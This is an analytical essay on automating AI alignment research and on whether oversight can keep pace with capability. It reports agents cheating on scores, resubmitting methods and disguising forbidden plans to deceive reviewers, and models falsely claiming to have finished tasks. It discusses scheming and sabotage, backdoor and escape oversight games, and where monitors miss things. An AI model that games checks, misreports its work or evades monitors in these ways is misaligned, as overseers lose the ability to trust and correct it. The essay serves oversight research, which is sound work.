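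The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples, drawn from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, closed 72 per cent.

The result is striking for so little data, but the comparison favours the agent. The 65 per cent comes from the Petri audit score that the agent had been optimising, not from a hidden test. Anthropic estimates that the agent's solution was about 15,000 times more efficient, but this compares repairing ten faults with the company's full training, which has to prepare the model for far more. The team also did not test whether the repair would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

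Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than its target, Opus 4.8. They scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. The experiment shows that an agent can improve a model about as capable as itself when it has a usable score. It provides little evidence about whether an agent can improve a model that it and its judge can no longer understand.

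### Checking the researchers for cheating

After each search, a monitor read the agents' full transcripts, including their reasoning, and passed suspicious ones to Claude Opus 4.8 for review. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4 per cent. Some involved more than one kind:

- In 26 transcripts, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.
- In ten, it built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark.
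- In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer of its proposal would approve it.

Only one of these attempts reached the top three in its search, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. The eight disguised plans are more worrying even though none succeeded, because those agents understood the rule and tried to mislead the system that enforced it.

The true rate of cheating could be higher, because Chen and colleagues did not measure how much the monitoring missed. If it caught only half of the cheating, about 5 per cent of the transcripts would contain some. The same model, Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code and reviewed the suspicious transcripts, so the reviewer may have shared the agents' blind spots.

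Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because plans to cheat still tend to appear in Opus 4.8's reasoning, but it warns that this may not be true of future models. The hidden tests are a better safeguard, since they don't depend on a reviewer's judgement or on what the agent writes down.

People could check the research themselves, but there is a lot of it. One person spending 20 minutes on each of 1,601 short papers would need about 13 weeks of full-time work, without rerunning any experiments. The post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, described in dense jargon, and researchers who read through the records often misunderstood what had happened. The agents sometimes cheated openly when told to raise a score, and it was hard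 to predict which runs would go wrong.

The Arcadia projects also had problems that a cheating monitor would not solve, because an agent can follow every rule and still spend days improving the wrong thing. The scores often did not measure what the researchers cared about, and the agents often misunderstood the purpose of the task.

### Research without a score

When an agent is trying to raise its score on a benchmark, it learns after each attempt whether it has made progress. With an open question, it has to decide what would count as an answer, and it may not find out that it chose badly until a person reads the finished work.

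Much research on oversight asks open questions. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in earlier models for anyone to write one. Agents working on these faults have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the history of earlier generations to predict which faults the next generation of models will have, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new fault into a realistic test. They have not yet shown that either would work.

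Slow experiments are another obstacle. The agents could try so many methods because each took about 30 minutes to train. But some faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each attempt took three days, five agents working in parallel would need three months for 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore think progress on such faults may be slower than progress in capability, where feedback is easier to get.

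They also agree with Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is more dangerous when it has to rely on flawed human judgement instead of a score. They chose faults that have benchmarks partly to avoid that danger, so their success is not evidence that agents can be trusted with research that people find hard to judge.

### Does a more capable researcher do better?

None of these studies measured what capability contributes by giving weaker and stronger agents the same research problem under the same conditions. Opus 4.6 succeeded at one problem in April 2026 and Opus 4.8 at ten in August, but the problems, rules and tools changed along with the model, so these results don't establish a trend.

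The system around an agent can also greatly affect its results. Chen and colleagues repeated the search for a sycophancy remedy with parts of the system removed. The agents closed 17.1 per cent of the gap without the shared forum, compared with 23.3 per cent with it, and 20.7 per cent without the literature survey, compared with 29.4 per cent with it. These were single runs, and the complete system's results ranged from 23.3 to 29.4 per cent, so the exact losses are uncertain. But an improvement from one study to the next could come from a better forum or survey as easily as from a better model.

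A proper test would give several generations of a model the same problem, tools and computing budget, repeat each search several times, and compare the resulting methods on hidden benchmarks. It would also need to record how often each generation cheated and how much of the cheating a fixed monitor caught. A more capable agent might score higher because it found better methods or because it got better at gaming the score, and researchers could not tell which from the score alone.

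## Why might safety work done by AI look sound and be wrong?

Research done by AI can go wrong even when every agent follows the rules and tries to help. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine this possibility and assume throughout that no agent is sabotaging the work. An agent that cheats on a benchmark, by contrast, breaks a rule, and a monitor or a hidden test may catch it.

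In one scenario, each model in a series helps to align the next. Copies of the current model work with human researchers on an overall safety assessment of its successor, which estimates the probability that the successor is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, which excludes occasional cheating on a test. If the estimated probability is high enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps assess the model after it. A wrong assessment could therefore release a dangerous model and give it a part in judging the next one.

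The argument has five premises:

1. The assessment must show low risk and also be calibrated, so that of all the models given a 1 per cent risk, about one in 100 really is scheming.
2. Producing it involves important judgements that people systematically get wrong.
3. Agents that learn from those judgements will make systematic errors that human reviewers don't notice.
4. These errors will be harder to notice than the errors in research done by people.
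5. Developers can't count on correcting them through experience, because the first sign of an error may be a catastrophe.

If all this is true, a developer could follow a careful process, find nothing wrong and release an unsafe model. The calibration requirement only defines success, but the other items on the list are at least partly claims about how people and models behave, so evidence can support or weaken them.

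### Tasks that people can't judge reliably

A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear standards of success, and experts agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task has no such standards, but people may still judge it well. For example, almost everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though nobody can write down exact rules for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Asking more people doesn't help if they all tend to err in the same direction. One such task is deciding what a set of honesty tests shows about a model that will have far more power and freedom than it had in the tests.

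Alignment research has many such tasks because researchers can't measure what they care about. A team that wants a model to write better code can have it write code and count the failures. But nobody can safely test whether a powerful model would cause a disaster by giving it the chance. Researchers study substitutes instead, such as honesty tests, models with planted flaws and readings of activations, and then have to judge how much the results reveal about what a powerful model would do with a real chance to cause a disaster. A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay makes a similar contrast, arguing that a company can ultimately check its capabilities research against its revenue and can try again after a failure.

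Experts have misjudged evidence for long periods before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. More recently, a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease contained clear evidence of fraud, but other researchers cited it thousands of times, and the theory it supported guided the field for nearly 20 years. Physicists could correct their mistake because their theories made predictions that experiments could refute. Errors last longer where such tests are slow or weak.

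These cases show that whole fields can be wrong, but they don't show how often alignment researchers are wrong. Carlsmith points out that much alignment research is unusually easy to test, because researchers can run experiments on a model in hours and look directly at its internals. He only partly disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues, because they all think the hardest judgement comes at the end, when somebody has to draw a conclusion about a new model from many experiments.

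People still make most of these judgements. Later, agents may also invent the measures that other agents try to improve. A flaw in such a measure would affect every result that relied on it.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers make mistakes too, so Bowkis and colleagues have to explain why automation would make matters worse. They give five reasons.

The best-supported explanation is that developers train models to produce work that people approve of, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent's papers contain 90 obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. They miss 18 of the 100 errors. If training then removes errors at the same rates, nine obvious and nine subtle ones remain. The papers have improved, but reviewers will now miss half of the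 remaining errors, up from 18 per cent before training.

The result is worse if training also teaches a model to make its errors convincing. This happened in the experiment where training on human approval led judges to accept more wrong answers. Greenblatt told Transformer that reinforcement learning also discourages a model from pointing out problems in its own work, because that would lower its reward. Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures that developers published in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible programming tasks, and in another test GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29 per cent of samples to have finished the task. These figures show that models misrepresent failed work, but not that they would fool competent reviewers, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

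Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, because no person would make them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model being tested. That mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it. Less obvious clues could also reveal the test's purpose, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from details that people overlook.

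Errors may also go unnoticed because agents can produce far more research than people can review carefully, and because some of it may eventually depend on concepts that people can't follow. Reviewers already face too much material, as the Hugging Face investigators found with their thousand pages of analysis. The second problem is still a prediction, and a developer could refuse to rely on arguments that people can't understand.

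Copies of one model share weights, training data and habits, so their papers may share assumptions that nobody has noticed. Those assumptions can make an assessment wrong even if every paper is correct.

### Ten sound studies and one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish errors within a single result from errors in combining results. They illustrate the second kind with ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models come to behave as they do. They give no numbers, so the ones below are illustrative.

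Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is scheming. Agents carry out ten studies, and each gives a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. The odds of scheming, which are the probability that the model is scheming divided by the probability that it isn't, start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

If the studies are independent, each one halves the odds:

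0.25 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 0.25/1,024 ≈ 0.00024

This is a probability of about 0.02 per cent.

Now suppose all ten studies rest on one assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model would give the same reassuring results as any other, so the studies show nothing. Taken together, the ten results are then

0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

times as likely from a scheming model as from one that isn't scheming. The odds become 0.25 × 0.101 ≈ 0.025, which is a probability of about 2.5 per cent, a hundred times higher.

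| Reassuring studies | Probability of scheming if the studies are independent | Probability of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 0.78% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

A developer willing to accept a risk of 0.1 per cent would release this model if it treated the studies as independent, although the real risk is 25 times that limit. More studies of the same kind would hardly help, because the probability of scheming can't fall below about 2.4 per cent however many the agents add. Testing the assumption would help much more. If the chance that it is false fell from 10 to 1 per cent, the ten existing studies would bring the probability of scheming down to 0.27 per cent.

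This calculation is simple only because the shared assumption is known. Real studies may share several assumptions, including some that nobody has written down. A group of studies can also be dependent even when every pair of them is independent. These dependencies can change suddenly. If a new model became able to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

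Human researchers also share assumptions, as physicists did when they believed in the aether. Whether automation makes the problem worse depends on whether AI systems make the same mistakes as each other more often than people do.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using models from several companies might seem to solve the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how different such models really are. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, since two excellent models agree mostly because both are right. The team therefore measured agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce:

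similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and each question has *m* options, it is

*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*m* − 1)

Two independent models that are each right 80 per cent of the time on four-option questions would be expected to agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65 per cent, of them. If two models with that accuracy actually agree 75 per cent of the time, their similarity score is about 0.28. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. Goel and colleagues calculate observed agreement from the probability a model gives to each option, so a model that is almost undecided between two answers counts as partly agreeing with both.

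One study sorted 130 models into five groups by their accuracy on two collections of multiple-choice questions, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a Llama model 67 per cent correct, though on the multiple-choice version the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the Qwen model 41 per cent. In weak-to-strong supervision, students gained more from teachers whose mistakes differed from their own. If strong models grow more alike,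 AI judges will become less independent and models will learn less from one another.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result for more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On another, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model serving as judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted the wrong answers it would have given.

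Random choice is a low bar for comparison, since people are also drawn to the same tempting wrong answers. Mistakes in the answer key could also create some of the trend. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports faulty keys in several benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, one of the two that Goel and colleagues used. If the key is wrong on five questions out of 100, two models that know nearly everything will give the same correct answers to those five, and the marking will count them as shared errors. These five could be most of a very strong model's apparent errors but only a small part of a weak model's, so a faulty key could make strong models' errors look more similar than they are.

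Models still share many errors in newer tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

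*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) appears to contradict the trend. On its commonsense questions, the weaker open models overlapped most in their failures, and Claude Opus 4.7, the most able of the 12 models, was the least like the others. But the study did not correct for how many questions each model failed, and models that fail more questions overlap more by chance. If two independent models each fail half the questions at random, both will fail about a third of the questions that at least one of them fails. If each fails a tenth, that share drops to about a twentieth. Some of the difference between weak and strong models would therefore appear even if the models' errors were unrelated.

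### How much a second opinion adds

Shared errors limit what a developer gains by asking several models to check the same work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. If *φ* is the average correlation between the judges' errors, a panel of *k* judges is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

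independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. No number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

On the main set of questions, the panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. In a safety review, unanimous approval by several models is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks.

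Kohli also reports a figure of 5.79 independent votes for human annotators on the same questions, which bears directly on whether AI errors are more correlated than human ones. But the comparison favours people, because the correct answer was defined as whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their shared mistake counted as correct. The test therefore can't detect the errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear most in human reviewers. Newer models have also since surpassed those on the panel.

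Choosing models that differ reduces shared errors somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions, since texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. Pairs of models whose writing was less alike by this measure also shared fewer errors on ten unrelated benchmarks, even after allowing for capability. The least alike pairs still shared more errors than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most alike pairs. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) adds that measures of diversity are easily confused with capability. After the researchers separated the two, models that shared more errors still tended to gain less from voting.

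Disagreement between models can also help people find errors, even when agreement is weak evidence that the models are right. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, found that a second model's disagreement was a better sign of error than the first model's own uncertainty. A developer could therefore use a second model to decide which results people should examine, but this would miss errors that both models make. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, although it compared them on only 46 questions.

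These experiments all used short questions with known answers, whereas a research project contains hundreds of choices. Two agents might give the same wrong answer on an exam and still design different experiments. Or they might share deeper assumptions than any exam can show. Finding out which is true would take a separate experiment.

### Judging the work or trusting its source

Carlsmith replies that people can judge the source of the work as well as the work itself. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because few people could invent such a story. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same story would prove almost nothing. As models improve, a persuasive report becomes weaker evidence on its own, and reviewers need to know more about the model that wrote it.

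They could learn this by studying the model's behaviour in a wide range of situations and by examining its internals. Carlsmith thinks studying behaviour can be very powerful, even without much insight into the internals, provided the model isn't deliberately misleading the researchers. But such studies are also alignment research, and can share a false assumption as the ten studies above did. Evidence about a model's trustworthiness is therefore most useful when it depends on different assumptions from the research it is meant to support.

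Carlsmith would first automate research that can be tested with scores, experiments or proofs. Developers would then use large amounts of this automated research to find better ways of checking conceptual work, such as a safety strategy that nobody can test yet.

For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields arrive at the same results when working with the model. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them.

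Companies have commercial reasons to solve the same problem, since they also want to trust AI systems with biology and business strategy. Carlsmith finds this only slightly reassuring, because a bad business plan usually does less harm than a bad safety assessment, and a solution might come too late or only with more dangerous models. He also accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because somebody has to fit different kinds of evidence together. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do enough of this work themselves for the first generation of automated researchers.

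### Three ways to avoid the hard judgements

A developer could restrict agents to crisp tasks and leave the rest to people. Chen and colleagues recommend something close to this after experimenting with automated researchers. This restriction would prevent many of the errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe, but the judgements left to people would again limit the gain in speed.

Tasks with clear success criteria also involve judgements that can go unnoticed. An agent that runs red-teaming tests has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up each test, how to interpret what the tested model does and which results to report. A person who assesses the model's safety relies on these choices, perhaps without knowing that the agent made them.

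Another possibility is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that people can't. For example, a model could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a better one. The two tasks look similar, but a model that perfectly predicts the results of a flawed test has learned only how that test behaves. Researchers also can't directly measure whether the skill has carried over, because they can't score the harder task.

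Carlsmith suggests an indirect way to check whether a model can handle problems that people can't evaluate. If people can evaluate physics problems at levels one and two but not at level three, they can train a model on level one and test it on level two. Success would be some evidence that the model will also cope with level three. The evidence is weaker if the levels differ in kind, for example because a false but attractive answer first appears at level three. Bowkis and colleagues argue that models' skill at writing, a fuzzy task, doesn't show that such skills carry over, because people are good judges of writing and developers could train models on it directly.

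The remaining approach is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, as debate and recursive reward modelling try to do. This helps only if the parts are easier to judge. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, no matter how many pieces it was split into.

Even if the parts of a task are easy, somebody has to combine them. In the example of the ten studies, ten reviewers could each correctly report that a study's result was twice as likely from a model that isn't scheming. Multiplying their answers would still understate the risk a hundredfold, because no reviewer was asked what the studies had in common. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods of this kind don't solve this problem well. They mention two partial remedies. Safety engineers have proposed drawing a network that shows which pieces of evidence depend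 on which, though it would include only the dependencies somebody has noticed. An agent could also condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people have less to read and fewer results to combine. Developers would score these studies by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them.

### Sabotage and the sceptics' objection

Everything so far assumes that the agents are not working against their developers. Whether they would deliberately sabotage research is a separate question with its own evidence. If they did, people would need much stricter checks, because an agent could choose errors that are hard to notice and could hold back good work. Anthropic considers sabotage worth preparing for soon, since the first models to do important alignment research on their own may be the ones that attempt it.

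Some sceptics think this premise can't be set aside. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, and others argue that any system able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to rely on. In a version of this view that Carlsmith calls "if science then scheming", serious science requires a system that understands its own situation and plans towards long-term goals. Such a system would eventually reflect on what it really wants, find that this differs from what people want, and act against them.

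A common answer is that a model may be useful before it can solve the whole problem. It can run experiments, look for signs of scheming or help to build a slightly better researcher, and people can check much of this work. Carlsmith argues that building a trustworthy human-level researcher is no harder than building a trustworthy superintelligence, and probably much easier. He adds that individual tasks may not require long-term goals, even if the field as a whole has one. An agent that analyses one network's internals for an afternoon may need to know little about the wider world.

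Carlsmith notes that the sceptics are making a prediction about how much science models can do without scheming. Automated researchers have now improved methods on well-defined problems, which supports the claim that AI can give some useful help early. This doesn't settle the argument, because progress on those problems could be scored, and the sceptics are mainly concerned with the original thinking a full solution would need. AI might also become dangerous earlier than Carlsmith hopes, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did serious harm without being able to solve alignment.

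*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* points out that "solve alignment" is a very vague instruction to give even a trusted system, and that people would still have to judge whether the system's plan was any good. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that a handover to AI systems that do research at roughly human level might go well at first and make people complacent.

### Which premises has anyone tested?

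The evidence for the argument is uneven. Experiments support the claim that training on human approval can make errors harder to notice, although they used small models and hurried judges. Many studies show that models share mistakes on short questions. The claims about mistakes that no person would make and arguments that no person could follow rest on examples and reasoning, as does the central comparison between AI-produced and human research. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI-produced research *could* contain more errors after review than equivalent human research, and they measured neither.

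The claim that developers can't learn from experience is also partly empirical. If models fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, developers will get warnings, as they have from recent incidents. But a model that schemes competently would avoid small failures that might give it away, so a lack of warnings would not be reassuring.

Researchers could test several of these premises now if they use questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research finished after a model's training cutoff and tasks that only experts can judge. One proposed experiment would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while an AI-assisted human team tries to find them. Another would test whether agents can correctly forecast events that depend on one another, which requires the same skill as combining related studies.

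Testing whether AI errors are harder to spot than human errors requires a different design. Researchers could give people and AI agents the same questions, wait until later work settles the answers, and then ask reviewers to find the errors in both sets of papers without telling them who wrote each one. If reviewers missed about the same share of errors in both sets, that would cast doubt on the claim that AI errors are harder to spot, although automation would still increase the number of undetected errors by producing more papers.

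## Is assurance keeping pace with capability?

An overseer tested this year will have to judge a stronger model next year. Assurance keeps pace only if people can gather enough evidence about each new model before they have to decide whether to rely on it. To study whether oversight can keep up, researchers have had models of different strengths play games in which one side checks and the other tries to escape detection.

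### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, rated overseers and targets with the Elo system, which ranks chess players. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the target's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its target wins 50 per cent of the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24 per cent of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9 per cent.

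The team measured each model's general ability by its Chatbot Arena rating, which is based on people voting for the better of two models' answers. They then had the models play one another and gave each model two more ratings per game, one as the overseer and one as the target. Comparing these with general ability shows how much better models get at each role as their general ability increases.

They used four games:

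- **Mafia.** Five villagers, who are the overseers, try to work out which player is secretly the Mafia member before that player eliminates too many of them.
- **Debate.** A judge, who is the overseer, decides which of two opposing debaters is right.
- **Backdoor Code.** The target hides a fault in a program that still passes its usual tests but goes wrong on one input the target has chosen. The overseer inspects the program.
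- **Wargames.** One model plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company, and another plays the monitor that tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides who won.

| Game | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated oversight success when the target is 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Target | 10.0% |
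| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

The middle column supports the hopeful argument, since overseers gained more than targets in three of the four games. Even in Backdoor Code, stronger models did better mainly because more of their altered programs worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely than those of weaker models to get past the overseer.

The success rates in the last column are much less encouraging. The 51.7 per cent for debate is hardly better than chance, since a judge who guesses will be right half the time. The other three rates are too low for anyone to rely on such an overseer alone. Engels and colleagues also found that success generally falls further as the gap grows.

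A gap of 400 points is large by present standards. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic's best model had an Arena rating of 1,503 in March 2026, OpenAI's had 1,481 and DeepSeek's had 1,424. A developer that used a rival's current model as an overseer would therefore face a much smaller gap. But these ratings depend on people's votes. People may not notice the difference between two answers that are both too advanced for them to judge, so the true gaps could be wider than the measured ones.

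The games are also simplified. The researchers told the targets to deceive, and a model that role-plays an escape may behave differently from one that is really trying to escape. The backdoors were often obvious to people. The percentages are therefore more useful for showing how the gap affects oversight than for predicting how often a real overseer would succeed.

### Chains of overseers

If the capability gap is too large for an overseer, a developer could try to cross it in smaller steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The success rates in the table already assume that the developer has chosen the best number of steps. Engels and colleagues calculated these rates from the ratings and did not run any chains of overseers.

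A simple example shows when it helps to oversee a stronger model in steps. Suppose the final target is 400 points of general ability above the first overseer, the steps are equal and independent, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at both checking and evading. The chain of checks works only if every check succeeds. The "built-in advantage" here is the number of points by which checking is easier than evading for two equally capable models.

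| Built-in advantage of checking | One step | Two steps | Four steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% | 31% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% | 88% |

Without a built-in advantage, each overseer in the chain is more likely to lose than win, because it is weaker than its target. If the overseer is 200 points weaker at both of two steps, each step succeeds 24 per cent of the time, and both succeed only 6 per cent of the time.

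With an advantage of 400 points, the overseer wins half the time in a single step. If the gap is split into two steps, each check succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With ten steps, each check succeeds 89 per cent of the time, but all ten succeed only 31 per cent of the time. Chains of checks therefore help only where checking is easier than evading, and too many steps lower the overall success rate.

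Engels and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their fuller model, finding that a single step is best when the target has the advantage at equal ability. Nested oversight therefore requires more than the original premise that checking work is easier than producing it. A reviewer may find it easy to check an honest colleague's program and still miss a backdoor designed to get past reviewers.

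Real steps would not be independent. If an overseer passes a model with a subtle flaw, that model becomes the next overseer, and its flaw may make it miss more flaws. But a method that works at one step may be likely to work at the next, which would make the chain safer than the table suggests. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence could make errors worse or reduce them.

Developers would also have to succeed again with each generation of models. If every generation carries a probability *p* of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control after *n* generations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an illustrative 10 per cent per generation, that chance falls below half at the seventh generation, and at 1 per cent it falls below half at the 69th. Developers who replace their models faster would reach those generations sooner.

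### What would justify relying on an AI overseer?

To measure an overseer's miss rate, a developer needs cases where people know the right answer independently of the overseer. The developer can't work out that rate from the overseer's rating in a game.

The most direct way to measure an overseer's miss rate is to plant faults in code, transcripts or models and count how many it finds. The number of planted faults limits what the developer can conclude. Suppose the developer plants 300 faults and the overseer finds them all. An overseer with a true miss rate of 1 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 per cent, the developer would need to plant about 3,000 faults and the overseer would have to find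 every one.

This limit applies only to faults like those planted. If four-fifths of real faults resemble the planted ones, and the overseer misses 1 per cent of those but half of the rest, it misses nearly 11 per cent of all real faults. Planting more faults of the same kind would not reveal this. An overseer might also recognise planted faults as a test, just as targets recognise staged audits.

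Developers also need to hold back some of the planted faults when choosing an overseer. If they try many overseers on the same faults and choose the best, its score will be partly luck. Testing the chosen overseer on the held-back faults would usually reveal this. Developers also have to keep both sets of faults out of later models' training data.

A second overseer from another developer may catch what the first misses, but models from different companies share many mistakes. Suppose two overseers each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1 per cent. If half of each overseer's misses came from a shared blind spot, both would miss more than 5 per cent. Testing the two on the same planted faults would show how often both miss the same fault, for those kinds of fault.

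People can also read a sample of the work, which is the only one of these checks likely to reveal a kind of fault that nobody thought to plant. But this works only if the fault is fairly common. If one approved transcript in 10,000 contains serious misbehaviour, a random sample of 300 has a 97 per cent chance of containing none. People would have to read about 30,000 transcripts for a 95 per cent chance of including one. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about two and a half years full-time.

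Which transcripts people read matters as much as how many. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people. Reading these cases helps the company respond to misbehaviour its monitor has already found. To learn what the monitor misses, people would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

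Tests that plant faults for an overseer to find can be more convincing when outsiders are involved, because a developer has an interest in planting faults its overseer will catch. METR's *Featured Research* lists a project from March 2026 in which METR red-teamed Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. Such a test has to be repeated whenever the overseer or the system it monitors changes substantially, so the faster development moves, the sooner the result goes out of date.

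### How fast is capability moving?

The most detailed public figures on speed come from Anthropic, an AI developer. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models carry out. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

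Claude led less than 1 per cent of this work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The index therefore uses AI's judgement to measure reliance on AI, and outsiders can't tell how often that judgement was wrong.

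The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent also doesn't measure how much more capable Claude became, because many tasks may have been just below AL4 in February and a moderate improvement could have moved them all to that level. The change still matters for oversight, because at AL3 people direct the work closely and see much of it as it happens, whereas at AL4 they mainly supervise.

In November, METR followed with an outside estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data and staff interviews. According to a summary by Globaia, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not be surprising. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. It also judges that AI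 cannot yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

Suppose a developer replaces its main model every four months and needs two months to test an overseer against it. The result is useful for the remaining two months. If development doubles in speed and testing does not, the next model arrives just as the tests finish.

Readers can't check much of METR's estimate because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR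 is worried about.

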